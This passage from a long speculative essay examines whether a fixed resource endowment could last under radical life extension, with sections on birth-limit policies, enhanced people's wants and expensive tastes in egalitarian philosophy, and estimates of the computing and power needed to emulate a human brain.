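A well-known estimate of population growth also depends on extended fertility. In testimony from 2002 that More quotes, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky calculated that if Americans became immortal, a birth rate of 15 per thousand people would double the population in about 53 years. He found this reassuring, since growth would be slower than in the baby boom after the Second World War. At that pace, though, a ten-thousandfold reserve would last only about 700 years. The birth rate could stay at 15 per thousand only if people kept having children for as long as they lived. If women still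 stopped at 50, the rate would fall as an ever larger share of the population passed that age.

The usual reply is that people who expect to live for centuries will be in no hurry to have children. They might spend their first hundred years studying, travelling and changing partners, and they might never have children at all. People in rich countries already postpone having children, and many end up with fewer than they planned.

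Caswell (2026), in *Delayed reproduction has unexpected effects on population growth and structure*, gives a reason not to rely on later births to slow population growth. He shows that the effect reverses when fertility is below replacement. Each generation is then smaller than the last, so putting more years between generations slows the decline. He finds this in data from Japan and Slovakia, both of which went from growth to decline. Demographers have long believed that later births slow growth. In 1925 Dublin and Lotka calculated from American data that having children five years later would cut growth from 0.55 to 0.36 percent a year. China acted on the same idea in the early 1970s, when it told women to wait until 25 to marry and to leave at least four years between births.

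The effect of postponing births after ageing ends therefore depends on how many children people eventually have. If they have fewer than two per couple, waiting delays the approach to the limit P / (1 − r) but does not change the limit, which does not depend on the length of a generation. If they have 2.7 per couple, having them at 100 instead of 30 would make the reserve last well over three thousand years rather than roughly a thousand.

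The fact that people now postpone having children is also weak evidence about what they would do with no biological deadline. Some people who wait until 40 never have the child they wanted because it is too late, but with extended fertility they could have it at 140. Long lives would lower births permanently only if people who put off having a child gradually stopped wanting one, or felt they had raised enough. Both are plausible, since many parents today stop at two when they could have a third. But nobody has had the chance to start a second family 80 years after the first had grown up, so there is no direct evidence on how many would.

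### Choosing between a long life and children

Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice, under which anyone who uses life extension must accept a limit on how many children they have. People who want large families can still have them, but die at the usual age. He would set the limit low. According to Orbiter, if people lived to 150, keeping population from growing by more than a third would mean limiting births to an average of 0.5 per woman, or one child for every two women.

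Davis defends the policy mainly with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict people's liberty to keep them from harming others. Overpopulation would harm people who can't afford life extension or don't want it, as well as other living things. He adds that people who accept the treatment have in effect agreed to the limit that comes with it.

People who must choose between having children and living for centuries might protest that they never agreed to this choice, and that losing either is a serious harm. Davis argues that if not getting what one wants counted as a harm, a government couldn't even ban drunk driving. He also suggests that people may have a right to whatever medicine they need for a normal lifespan, but not to an abnormally long life.

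The first reply overlooks that losing several centuries of life is much worse than having to drive sober. The second would weaken as the treatment spread. Once most people lived for centuries, dying of old age at 85 would no longer be normal, and withholding the treatment would look more like withholding any other medicine. More argues that a doctor would not refuse to cure a child of pneumonia because the child might later step on people's toes, and that anyone who accepts death as a means of population control has trouble explaining why 70-year-olds should get medical care now. Davis allows that both sides may suffer real harm, and thinks the question then is whether a growing shortage or the frustrated wishes of would-be parents would be worse.

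Limits on births would also be hard to enforce. The obvious penalty for having a forbidden child would be to withdraw the parents' treatment, which would eventually kill them. Davis, in a later paper, considers the objection that radical life extension is probably wrong because society probably won't manage to limit births, but he rejects that conclusion. A large endowment also weakens the objection, since it would give governments centuries to find a workable rule.

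Rafi, in *The Life-Legacy Tradeoff*, suggests a voluntary and reversible version, in which people agree not to have children for as long as they have access to life extension. This would be gentler, but it wouldn't limit growth if people could leave and rejoin freely. Someone could give up the treatment for two years each century, have a child, age by two years and then resume it. If every woman did this, the population would grow at the 0.4 percent calculated above.

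For a large endowment, both proposals are stricter than necessary. A lifetime limit of two children per woman, however long she lived, would keep an ageless population slightly below replacement once accidental deaths were counted. Most people in rich countries already have two children or fewer. A government could impose the limit directly or issue tradable birth permits, and neither policy would require anyone to give up parenthood to stay alive.

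There is some evidence that people would accept fewer births in exchange for longer lives. The philosopher John Harris has suggested that if overpopulation became a problem, it might be better to limit reproduction than lifespan. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons, in which 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference began to reverse once lives exceeded 150 years, and only 52 percent chose a world of 2 million people living to 200. The respondents were comparing imaginary worlds, though, and did not have to give up having children themselves.

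People who expected to live for a thousand years would also have a selfish reason to accept a limit. If the population grew by 0.4 percent a year, one in ten of the people alive at the start would live to see the reserve run out.

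## Whether enhanced people would want more

Even if the number of claimants stopped growing, the endowment could run short if each of them used more. A thousandfold rise in demand per person would use up about ten of the 13.3 doublings in a ten-thousandfold reserve, as would a thousandfold rise in population. Human bodies now limit how much anyone can use, since a person can eat only so many meals and follow only one conversation at a time. Drugs, genetic changes or brain implants that gave people more than ordinary human abilities might remove some of these limits.

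### Which wants have a limit

Some needs, such as food, warmth and medical care, can be met in full. Someone who has eaten enough gains nothing from a second dinner. People always welcome more of most comforts, but care less about each addition. Positional goods, such as the best view in town or first place in a competition, stay just as scarce however rich everyone becomes. Some aims have no obvious stopping point, and a person who wants as many worlds settled, artworks made or descendants born as possible may value the thousandth as much as the first.

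Economists describe these differences with utility functions, which give the value a person places on an amount of resources x. Every doubling of resources adds the same value under logarithmic utility, u = ln x, while every added unit does under linear utility, u = x. The next table compares each gain with the value of a first doubling of resources to the same person.

| Kind of want | Gain from 10 times the resources | Gain from 1,000 times the resources |
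|---|---|---|
| A need that twice the present resources would fully meet | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 3.3 | 10 |
| Linear | 9 | 999 |
| Rank, if everyone else gains equally | 0 | 0 |

These people would also take very different risks. Suppose someone can bet half their wealth on a chance to multiply their total wealth by 1,000. With logarithmic utility, they should accept only if the chance of winning is at least about 1 in 11. With linear utility, about 1 in 2,000 is enough.

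A 0.01 percent share of the Sun's output gives people 70 percent of the possible gain under logarithmic utility, less than the 90 percent that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, but only 0.01 percent under linear utility. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that Bostrom doubted in an earlier paper that resources beyond a certain level would add little to human well-being. He reasoned that a very advanced society might have invented new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

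### What happiness surveys show

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness tends to rise with income up to about $60,000 to $90,000 a year and then flattens, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Later work has mostly contradicted this. For *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans on how they felt at that moment. How good they felt and how satisfied they were with their lives both rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low ones.

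Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the evidence together and found that happiness plateaus at higher incomes only among the least happy people. Killingsworth told Nautilus (*Does More Money Make Us Happier?*, 2023) that for the other 80 to 85 percent, a 10 percent rise in income goes with the same increase in happiness whether income is low or high. He said the data are good up to about $500,000 a year.

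He has since added two groups of very rich people from earlier studies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports that people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7 on average, and the wealthiest groups close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

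Other studies found that extra money adds less to happiness. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million, were only somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* describes a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries, which found that wealth above $1 million barely predicted happiness. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* finds that people's evaluation of their lives stops improving with income at about $95,000 a year worldwide, and at higher incomes in richer regions.

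Part of this disagreement is about how to draw the graph. Macmillan Learning notes that happiness rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, but the line flattens when plotted against plain dollars. An extra million dollars does little for someone who already has fifty million, and a small survey could easily miss the effect. But the surveys can't show that wants are unlimited either. The wealthiest groups are only about one point from the top of a seven-point scale, which leaves little room to record the effect of having a thousand times more money. The studies also don't prove that money causes happiness.

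It matters more for the endowment whether people enjoy being rich or being richer than others. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin described a paradox: incomes had risen in various countries, but reported happiness had not (Reason 2012). Some later researchers explained this by arguing that happiness depends on how people's incomes compare with those of others. If they are right, giving everyone a thousand times more income would leave people about as satisfied as before and still trying to outspend one another. Killingsworth's American data can't rule this out, because people with high incomes are also richer than most others.

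How rich people use their money is a better guide to what they want than how happy they say they are. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes estimated in 2004 that American households in the bottom fifth by income save less than 5 percent of their income, while the top 5 percent save more than 40 percent. The economist Christopher Carroll has argued that the richest households save more than they or their heirs could need for future spending. He thinks they want wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings. A few have found a use for almost any amount, such as Jeff Bezos, who said in 2018 that space travel was the only way he could see to spend a fortune the size of his.

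Most people's wants for comfort therefore look roughly logarithmic. People would always accept more, but they would lose fairly little by settling for a fixed portion of a very large economy. The concern is the few people with ambitions like Bezos's, and enhancement could make such ambitions more common.

### How enhancement could raise demand

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more well-being from resources than humans, and note that enhanced or emulated people might share some of them. They expect large changes to be harder to make in a biological brain, because these might require surgery or long adjustment of drugs, and because a radical change could destroy the person it was meant to benefit. Rapid copying and much faster thought mostly require a mind that runs as software, which has its own drawbacks. People who keep at least part of their biological brains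 could in principle undergo the other changes.

A larger mind is the simplest case. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the world now uses roughly 2,500 watts per person for all purposes. If someone made their mind a thousand times larger with machinery as efficient as the brain, thinking alone would take 20,000 watts, eight times what an average person uses today. A mind a million times larger would take 8,000 times today's average. If everybody had one, humanity would use about four fifths of a ten-thousandfold reserve without any extra births. If one person in a thousand had one, average demand would rise about ninefold.

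Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether well-being grows faster or slower than the resources a mind uses, but they suspect it would be a coincidence if human size were the best. If well-being grows faster, each expansion adds more well-being per unit of resources than the one before, and a person who cared about their own well-being would have no reason to stop.

More intense pleasure might not make people want more resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave animals stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers could correct this imbalance, or create pleasures beyond anything people now feel. Suppose a person's well-being is k × ln x, where x is their resources, and enhancement makes k ten times larger. They are much better off, but each doubling of resources still adds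 as much well-being as the previous doubling, and they have no more reason than before to gamble for a larger share. They might even want very little if they can feel bliss while sitting in a garden.

Boredom limits some wants and creates others. It stops people from eating the same delicious meal all day, but it also leads them to look for new restaurants. If people never tired of a favourite song, they would not need new ones. One concern in the Forum post is that a mind that couldn't get bored might become stuck on one pleasure, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of different things. Losing boredom would increase demand mainly among people with expensive pleasures, such as building palaces, who now stop when the novelty wears off.

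Very large demands seem most likely to come from larger projects. Today even a billionaire has limited attention and gets tired. Shulman and Bostrom imagine "super-achievers" who carry out ever more elaborate plans, each divided into smaller plans, without losing motivation or concentration. Such a person might want to understand all of mathematics, restore every extinct species or build a city around another star. Machines would supply the labour, so the main limits would be matter and energy.

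### How enhancement could make wants cheaper

People could also use enhancement to want less, for example by becoming content with virtual goods. A convincing virtual palace needs only computing power, and a game with software opponents could let every player become champion. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in status and power "structurally scarce". Virtual worlds would make it less scarce only for people who accept artificial rivals and audiences, since others need real rivals to know that they have lost.

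A more drastic method is to change the wants themselves. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds that could be satisfied by the existence of at least fourteen stars, or by someone pressing a particular red button once. Few people would choose to have such wants. A woman who cares about her family and her music has no reason, by her present standards, to become someone who cares about a button. But she might well choose to enjoy plain food more, or to stop envying her neighbours, because those changes would serve things she already values.

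A fixed portion of resources would encourage people to choose to want less, since it would go further for those with modest tastes. But they would then have less reason to save. If nothing limits inequality and the biggest savers grow richest, as Trammell expects, people with unlimited ambitions could come to own most resources even if nearly everyone else became easier to please. If nobody could sell their portion of an endowment, this could not happen within the endowment, but it still could in the rest of the economy.

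### Expensive tastes

If enhanced people wanted more, a society would have to decide whether to give it to them. Two simple rules for dividing resources give opposite answers. Suppose an ordinary person and an enhanced person share 100 units, and x units give the ordinary person a well-being of ln x and the enhanced person 10 × ln x, so that one unit leaves either of them at zero. Maximizing total well-being gives the enhanced person about 91 units, the point at which another unit would add equally to both. Making the two equally well off gives the enhanced person fewer than two units, because they need far less to reach the same well-being.

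The second rule, equality of welfare, has a well-known problem with people who need a lot to be happy. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, objects to it partly because people care about different things. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one will give up far more pleasure for it than the other, so making them equal in enjoyment leaves them unequal in what they care about more. His best-known example is Louis, who trains himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people (retold in Cohen 1989, *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*). Equality of welfare would give Louis extra money for them, but Dworkin would not, because he thinks a just society equalizes resources, including some compensation for disabilities, and leaves people to pay for their own tastes.

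Cohen would also refuse Louis extra resources, but only because Louis chose his taste. He compares Fred, who loves fishing, with Paul, who loves photography, hates fishing and can't help either preference. Photography costs much more than fishing, so Paul has a worse life on the same income. Dworkin doesn't object to this, since Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen thinks an egalitarian should subsidize Paul's photography, because justice should correct bad luck in people's tastes as well as in their abilities. ArtsJournal's *Equality, the arts, and the problem of expensive tastes* (2026) applies the case to public funding for the arts.

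An adult who chooses a larger mind and then finds an ordinary income unbearable is in Louis's position, and neither Dworkin nor Cohen would give them more. A child whose parents chose such a mind for them before birth, and who needs a hundred times the usual resources to avoid misery, is like Paul, and Cohen's principle supports a larger share. Dworkin makes an exception only for cravings that people wish they didn't have, so he would give nothing extra to a child who was glad of their unusual mind. Cohen finds this exception too narrow, because someone with an expensive love of music usually regrets only what it costs.

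Cohen also asks whether a person could now get rid of the disadvantage. If a cheap and harmless treatment would remove an expensive taste, society can offer the treatment instead of the money. That works for a craving but is much harder to defend for an enhanced mind, because reducing someone's mental abilities to normal might resemble brain damage. If it does, Cohen's principle would favour paying for what the enhanced person needs.

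The first enhanced people would mostly be adults who chose enhancement, but if their children inherited the changes, nearly all enhanced people within a few generations would have had no choice. Under Cohen's principle, per-person demand could then rise with every generation, while under Dworkin's it would stay fixed. A government that accepted Cohen's view could still make parents pay in advance for the extra needs they created.

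Another of Cohen's cases points towards lower demand. Jude starts with very modest wants, reads Hemingway and develops a desire to watch bullfights, but still needs less money than most people to be equally happy. Cohen would give him the fare to Spain, but also thinks it reasonable to pay him somewhat less than the normal stipend because he gets so much out of what he has. People whose enhancement made them easy to please would be in the same position. If the law reduced their stipends, people would have a good reason to avoid such enhancements or hide them.

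Unequal payments aren't necessarily unjust. According to the Forum post, many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this discrimination. The same argument could justify larger payments to ordinary humans, whose bodies cost more to support than software does, but it could justify them just as well for enhanced people who had greater needs through no fault of their own.

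### Agar's argument against creating needier people

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, fears something worse than expensive tastes: people whose needs would rightly come before everyone else's. *Moral status* is how much a being counts in its own right. Most people think that a cat counts for more than a rock and a person for more than a cat. Agar argues that enough cognitive enhancement could produce "post-persons", who would count for more than persons do. (Shulman and Bostrom call any being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*, to distinguish it from a super-beneficiary.)

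The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that this is possible. He holds that anyone who can reason about what to do and be held accountable has full moral status, and that reasoning better adds nothing to it. Agar replies that the threshold could work like the levels at a language school, where students in the intermediate class vary a good deal but one who improves enough moves up. He thinks ordinary people could not describe the next moral level, because anyone who truly understood the kind of reasoning that defined it would already have reached it. As evidence that it exists, he points to the three levels already found within the small range of minds we know, occupied by rocks, animals and persons. He thinks there are probably more in the unlimited range above.

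Agar then considers what post-persons would be entitled to. Researchers may perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for people, but they may not sacrifice one person to treat others. This might be because persons can reason, in which case post-persons would have to respect the same limit. Or it might be because persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case persons would lose this protection once post-persons existed. Agar thinks the second explanation fits better with how people treat animals. He also expects the victims to get little in return, since nobody would put a sick monkey ahead of human patients on the waiting list for a treatment developed through experiments on monkeys.

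Agar assumes that post-persons would always behave morally, so ordinary people could complain only about the decision to create post-persons. He argues that nobody has a duty to create such beings, so the right way to deal with their needs is to avoid creating them. He isn't certain that any of this would happen, but he compares it to climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to act.

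Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that how people treat animals doesn't show how Agar's post-persons would treat us, because people often mistreat animals and post-persons never mistreat anyone. To predict how they would treat us, we would need to know how animals would fare if people always treated them justly, which might include compensating them fully. Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might not be wrong even if it harmed ordinary people. He imagines a world of animals without people, and an observer who can add people at some cost to the animals. Adding people would not obviously be wrong, because their lives could be rich and valuable. The people who became post-persons would also benefit.

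Both of Agar's steps are open to doubt. Three examples are little evidence for a fourth level, and the treatment of monkeys is a poor model of justice. But enhanced people could win a dispute over the endowment without anyone being sacrificed, by persuading a court or a parliament that their needs should come first. A rule that reserves resources for humans would not protect ordinary people from this, because enhanced people would be human too. Equal portions fixed by law would protect ordinary people better, especially if everyone agreed to the law before anyone had been enhanced.

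### Giving up a claim on Earth

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) proposes that people should have to renounce their legal standing as human beings if they want to enhance themselves beyond certain limits. He expects fully automated companies to support humanity through taxes in a "long, comfortable retirement". People on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Those who went further would lose their subsidized income, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom once there.

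Moravec expanded the essay into a chapter of his book *Robot* (1999). The book keeps both the banishment and the severance pay, according to passages that Fehlinger (2001) copied into a mailing-list post. Moravec was mainly concerned about safety, because a person who became an extremely powerful machine could trample the planet by accident. He thought a complete ban would drive people to transform themselves in secret and lead to "very ugly confrontations".

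The proposal would also turn an open-ended demand into a single payment. If all claimants own equal parts of the endowment's capital and someone leaves with exactly one part, everyone who stays has as much as before. The person who left could then want a thousand times more, and the others would owe them nothing. Moravec weakens this advantage by suggesting that voters might let people hedge by sending one copy of themselves away with a subsidy while another, altered to prefer staying, remained on Earth. The endowment would then pay for the departure and still have to support the copy that stayed.

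Severance ends a legal claim but does not limit the power of those who leave. Moravec calls the emigrants "Exes" and expects them to redesign themselves continually and compete across the solar system. He thinks those who fail to keep up will probably be eaten, and others will reuse their matter and energy. Fehlinger quotes a passage from the book in which Moravec admits that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever". Many of the most ambitious people would leave, and they would compete for the sunlight and raw materials on which a growing endowment might depend.

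Someone can give up their own income under this bargain, but it is less clear that they can give up the income of a child born in space, who never accepted any payment. If such children could return to Earth and claim a share, emigration would only postpone the demand. If they could not, they would lose their share through a decision they had no part in, which is the kind of bad luck that Cohen thinks justice should correct.

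Any version would need a limit on enhancement and a way to check who had exceeded it. Otherwise, people could enlarge their minds in secret and keep their income, vote and home on Earth.

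## What it costs to run an emulated human mind

Someone who lived entirely as software would need no food, house or land, but would use computers and electricity whenever they were thinking. How much they used would depend on how detailed the model of their brain had to be and on its *speed-up*, the number of years it experiences per calendar year. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so all estimates of the computing and electricity needed depend on guesses about which details matter.

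*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to reproduce the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The difference matters for the endowment because a good imitation of a person has a much weaker claim to that person's portion than an emulation does.

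Emulating a human mind means scanning a brain to find out how its neurons connect, building a model of how those neurons behave, and running the model on a computer, connected to a real or virtual body.

### Scanning a brain

Today's method of scanning brains works only on dead ones and destroys them. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

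Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. In 2024 a consortium published one for the brain of a female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that proofreading the first version took 33 person-years. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*) and includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body.

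The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map would cost $7–21 billion. Since then, an AI system called PATHFINDER has made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If it achieved the same speedup on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $80–250 million, roughly as much as the imaging.

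A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse brain. In The New York Times (2025), Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, described mapping a human brain as "outside the range of what is possible" for now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and another proportional fall of that size would bring the cost of a human scan down to about $50 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as probably a few decades away, though automated research could shorten that considerably. The cost of scanning would limit who could become an emulation at first, but each person would pay it only once.

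### Building and running the model

A connectome records how many contacts, or synapses, join one neuron to another. It leaves out how strong each synapse is, how quickly it acts and how each neuron responds to signals. The simplest models do without this information. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model of the fly brain the same properties, and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. When they activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts responded. This approach may work less well for people, because learning shapes a mammal's cortex much more than a fly's brain. Mineault thinks the way a fly's brain functions depends mostly on the wiring itself.

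Recordings from living brains could supply the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's individual neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1 percent of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon record a whole mammal brain this way. Researchers would instead have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in small animals. In part of the mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger.

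Fly models can now control virtual bodies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed one that walks and grooms itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Its synapses never change, so it can't form memories. In November, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a model with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When they prompted it to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord were active in much the same pattern as in living flies, China Science Daily's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026) reports.

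That comparison with real neurons is better evidence than lifelike movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. An inaccurate model of a human brain could likewise talk like the person it was meant to copy if engineers had trained part of it to do so.

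The website summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers could faithfully capture brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Doing so would show which details an emulation can leave out, which would help determine how much a human emulation would cost to run.

### Why estimates of the computing differ

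Researchers usually measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Estimates for a human brain vary enormously because they assume different amounts of detail. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. It takes about 10 operations per neuron per millisecond, or roughly 10^15 a second for 86 billion neurons. A model that follows the electrical channels in the neuron's membrane takes about 1,200 per millisecond, or 10^17 a second for the whole brain. Dividing each neuron in that model into 10,000 sections with their own voltages raises the total to 10^21.

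The computing power needed also depends on how often the computer updates each synapse. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses. A computer that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, with one operation each time, needs 10^18 operations a second. With event-driven computing, it updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If that happens about once a second and each update takes ten operations, it needs 10^15. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven computing to save several orders of magnitude, but less in dense networks where neurons fire often.

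In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail at which someone might emulate a brain. They did not estimate the computing needed for the two coarsest levels or for a full quantum model. The table shows six of the others.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Signals of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 |
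| Voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He found 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Emulation may need more than these figures, because a program could do everything a particular person can do without having that person's memories or character, and it could use shortcuts that the brain doesn't.

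Other estimates are higher. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers that running a brain's algorithms takes at least 10^21 operations a second, which he thought would be out of reach this century. About 250,000 of the newest AI chips could now do that much arithmetic, and the largest data centres can hold them.

Work since then has not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They estimate the needs of two models, one with the simplest neurons and one with five sections per neuron and more realistic synapses. They conclude that running either at human scale would take a large cluster of AI chips, but no larger than the clusters leading companies already have. In 2024 Lu and colleagues used 14,000 graphics chips to run a human-scale model, though it didn't copy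 the wiring of any real person's brain.

Neither model in the 2025 estimates includes lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation built on either one could not form new memories. Few people would accept such a life, and adding the missing mechanisms would require more computation. 10^15 therefore looks optimistic for an emulation that someone would want to be. 10^18 is a reasonable middle case, but the true requirement could still be far higher.

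### Memory and data movement

Memory may cost more than arithmetic. NVIDIA's Rubin, an AI chip introduced in 2026, performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, uses roughly 2,000 watts and has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. A quarter of one chip could do 10^15 operations a second, but storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would fill the memory of about 350. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of individual neurons' signals would need 250 chips for the arithmetic and about 28,000 for the memory.

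The same imbalance appears with smaller brains. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that emulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations a second, which one chip can easily supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what the chip has.

The chip also has to fetch each synapse's data before using it. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* estimates that a network with 10^14 synapses would need to read about 10^14 bytes a second. That would take about a hundred high-end gaming cards, because each reads only about 10^12 bytes a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Neurons on different chips must also send signals to each other, and the connections between chips can become the main constraint.

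The gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast they move data has been widening. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers could avoid much of this problem by putting memory next to the circuits that use it, as the brain does. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine designed this way, holds 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. An emulated human brain would need about 800 times as many synapses.

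### The power one mind would use

If memory and connections are good enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, the electrical power P that an emulation needs is

P = R × s / e

where R is the number of operations per second at normal speed, s is the speed-up and e is the number of operations per second that the hardware performs per watt. For a Rubin chip at its peak, e is about 2 × 10^12.

| Speed-up | 10^15 operations per second | 10^18 operations per second |
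|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 watts | 500 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 500 kilowatts | 500 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 500 megawatts | 500 gigawatts |

The lowest-power emulation in the table uses 500 watts, which is 25 times as much as a biological brain but only a fifth of the 2,500 watts that the average person now uses for all purposes. An emulated person could therefore need less energy than a biological one. At 500 kilowatts, one emulation would use as much energy as 200 people do now. At 500 megawatts, it would use about half as much power as one of today's largest AI data centres, which draw close to a gigawatt. At 500 gigawatts, it would use about as much electricity as the United States.

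These figures are lower bounds for present hardware. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and a chip running at only a tenth of it would use up to ten times as much energy for the same work. The 350 chips that hold the synapses would probably draw tens of kilowatts even when almost idle, so the 500-watt figure assumes hardware with much more memory relative to its computing speed. Data centres also need power for cooling. A virtual body and surroundings would use less energy than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. Simulating the brain in greater detail would increase energy use much more. At 10^22 operations a second, one person thinking at normal speed would use five gigawatts.

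Suppose all eight billion people became emulations that each needed 10^15 operations a second at normal speed. Running at that speed, they would together use four terawatts, a fifth of the world's present energy use. At a speed-up of 1,000 they would use 200 times what the world uses now, and at 1,000,000 they would use 200,000 times as much. Even with no births, that is 20 times a reserve of 10,000 times present energy use. A reserve of 0.01 percent of the Sun's output would be large enough. Even if each person needed 10^18 operations a second at normal speed, eight billion people at a speed-up of a million would use only about a tenth of it.

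### What speed costs

In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on a society of emulations, Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation rises almost in proportion to its speed over a wide range. The parts of a brain work at the same time, so separate processors can handle them. In a slow emulation, each processor simulates many parts in turn. To double the speed, the owner can use twice as many processors and assign half as many parts to each. Once each processor has as few parts as it can usefully handle, more speed requires faster circuits, and the cost rises more steeply. Hanson thinks this might happen at around a million times human speed, and expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed.

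If cost is proportional to speed, a faster emulation costs more per calendar year but no more per year that it experiences. An emulation that needs 10^15 operations a second at normal speed uses 500 watts, or 4,380 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $440 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it 1,000 times faster costs about $440,000 per calendar year, but it experiences 1,000 years in that time, so each experienced year still costs about $440.

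An income fixed per calendar year would therefore limit how fast someone could live. If every claimant received 2,500 watts, an emulation that needed 10^15 operations a second for normal speed could run five times faster than that. One that needed 10^18 could run at only 1/200 of normal speed. Whether it should get more power is another case of the problem of expensive tastes.

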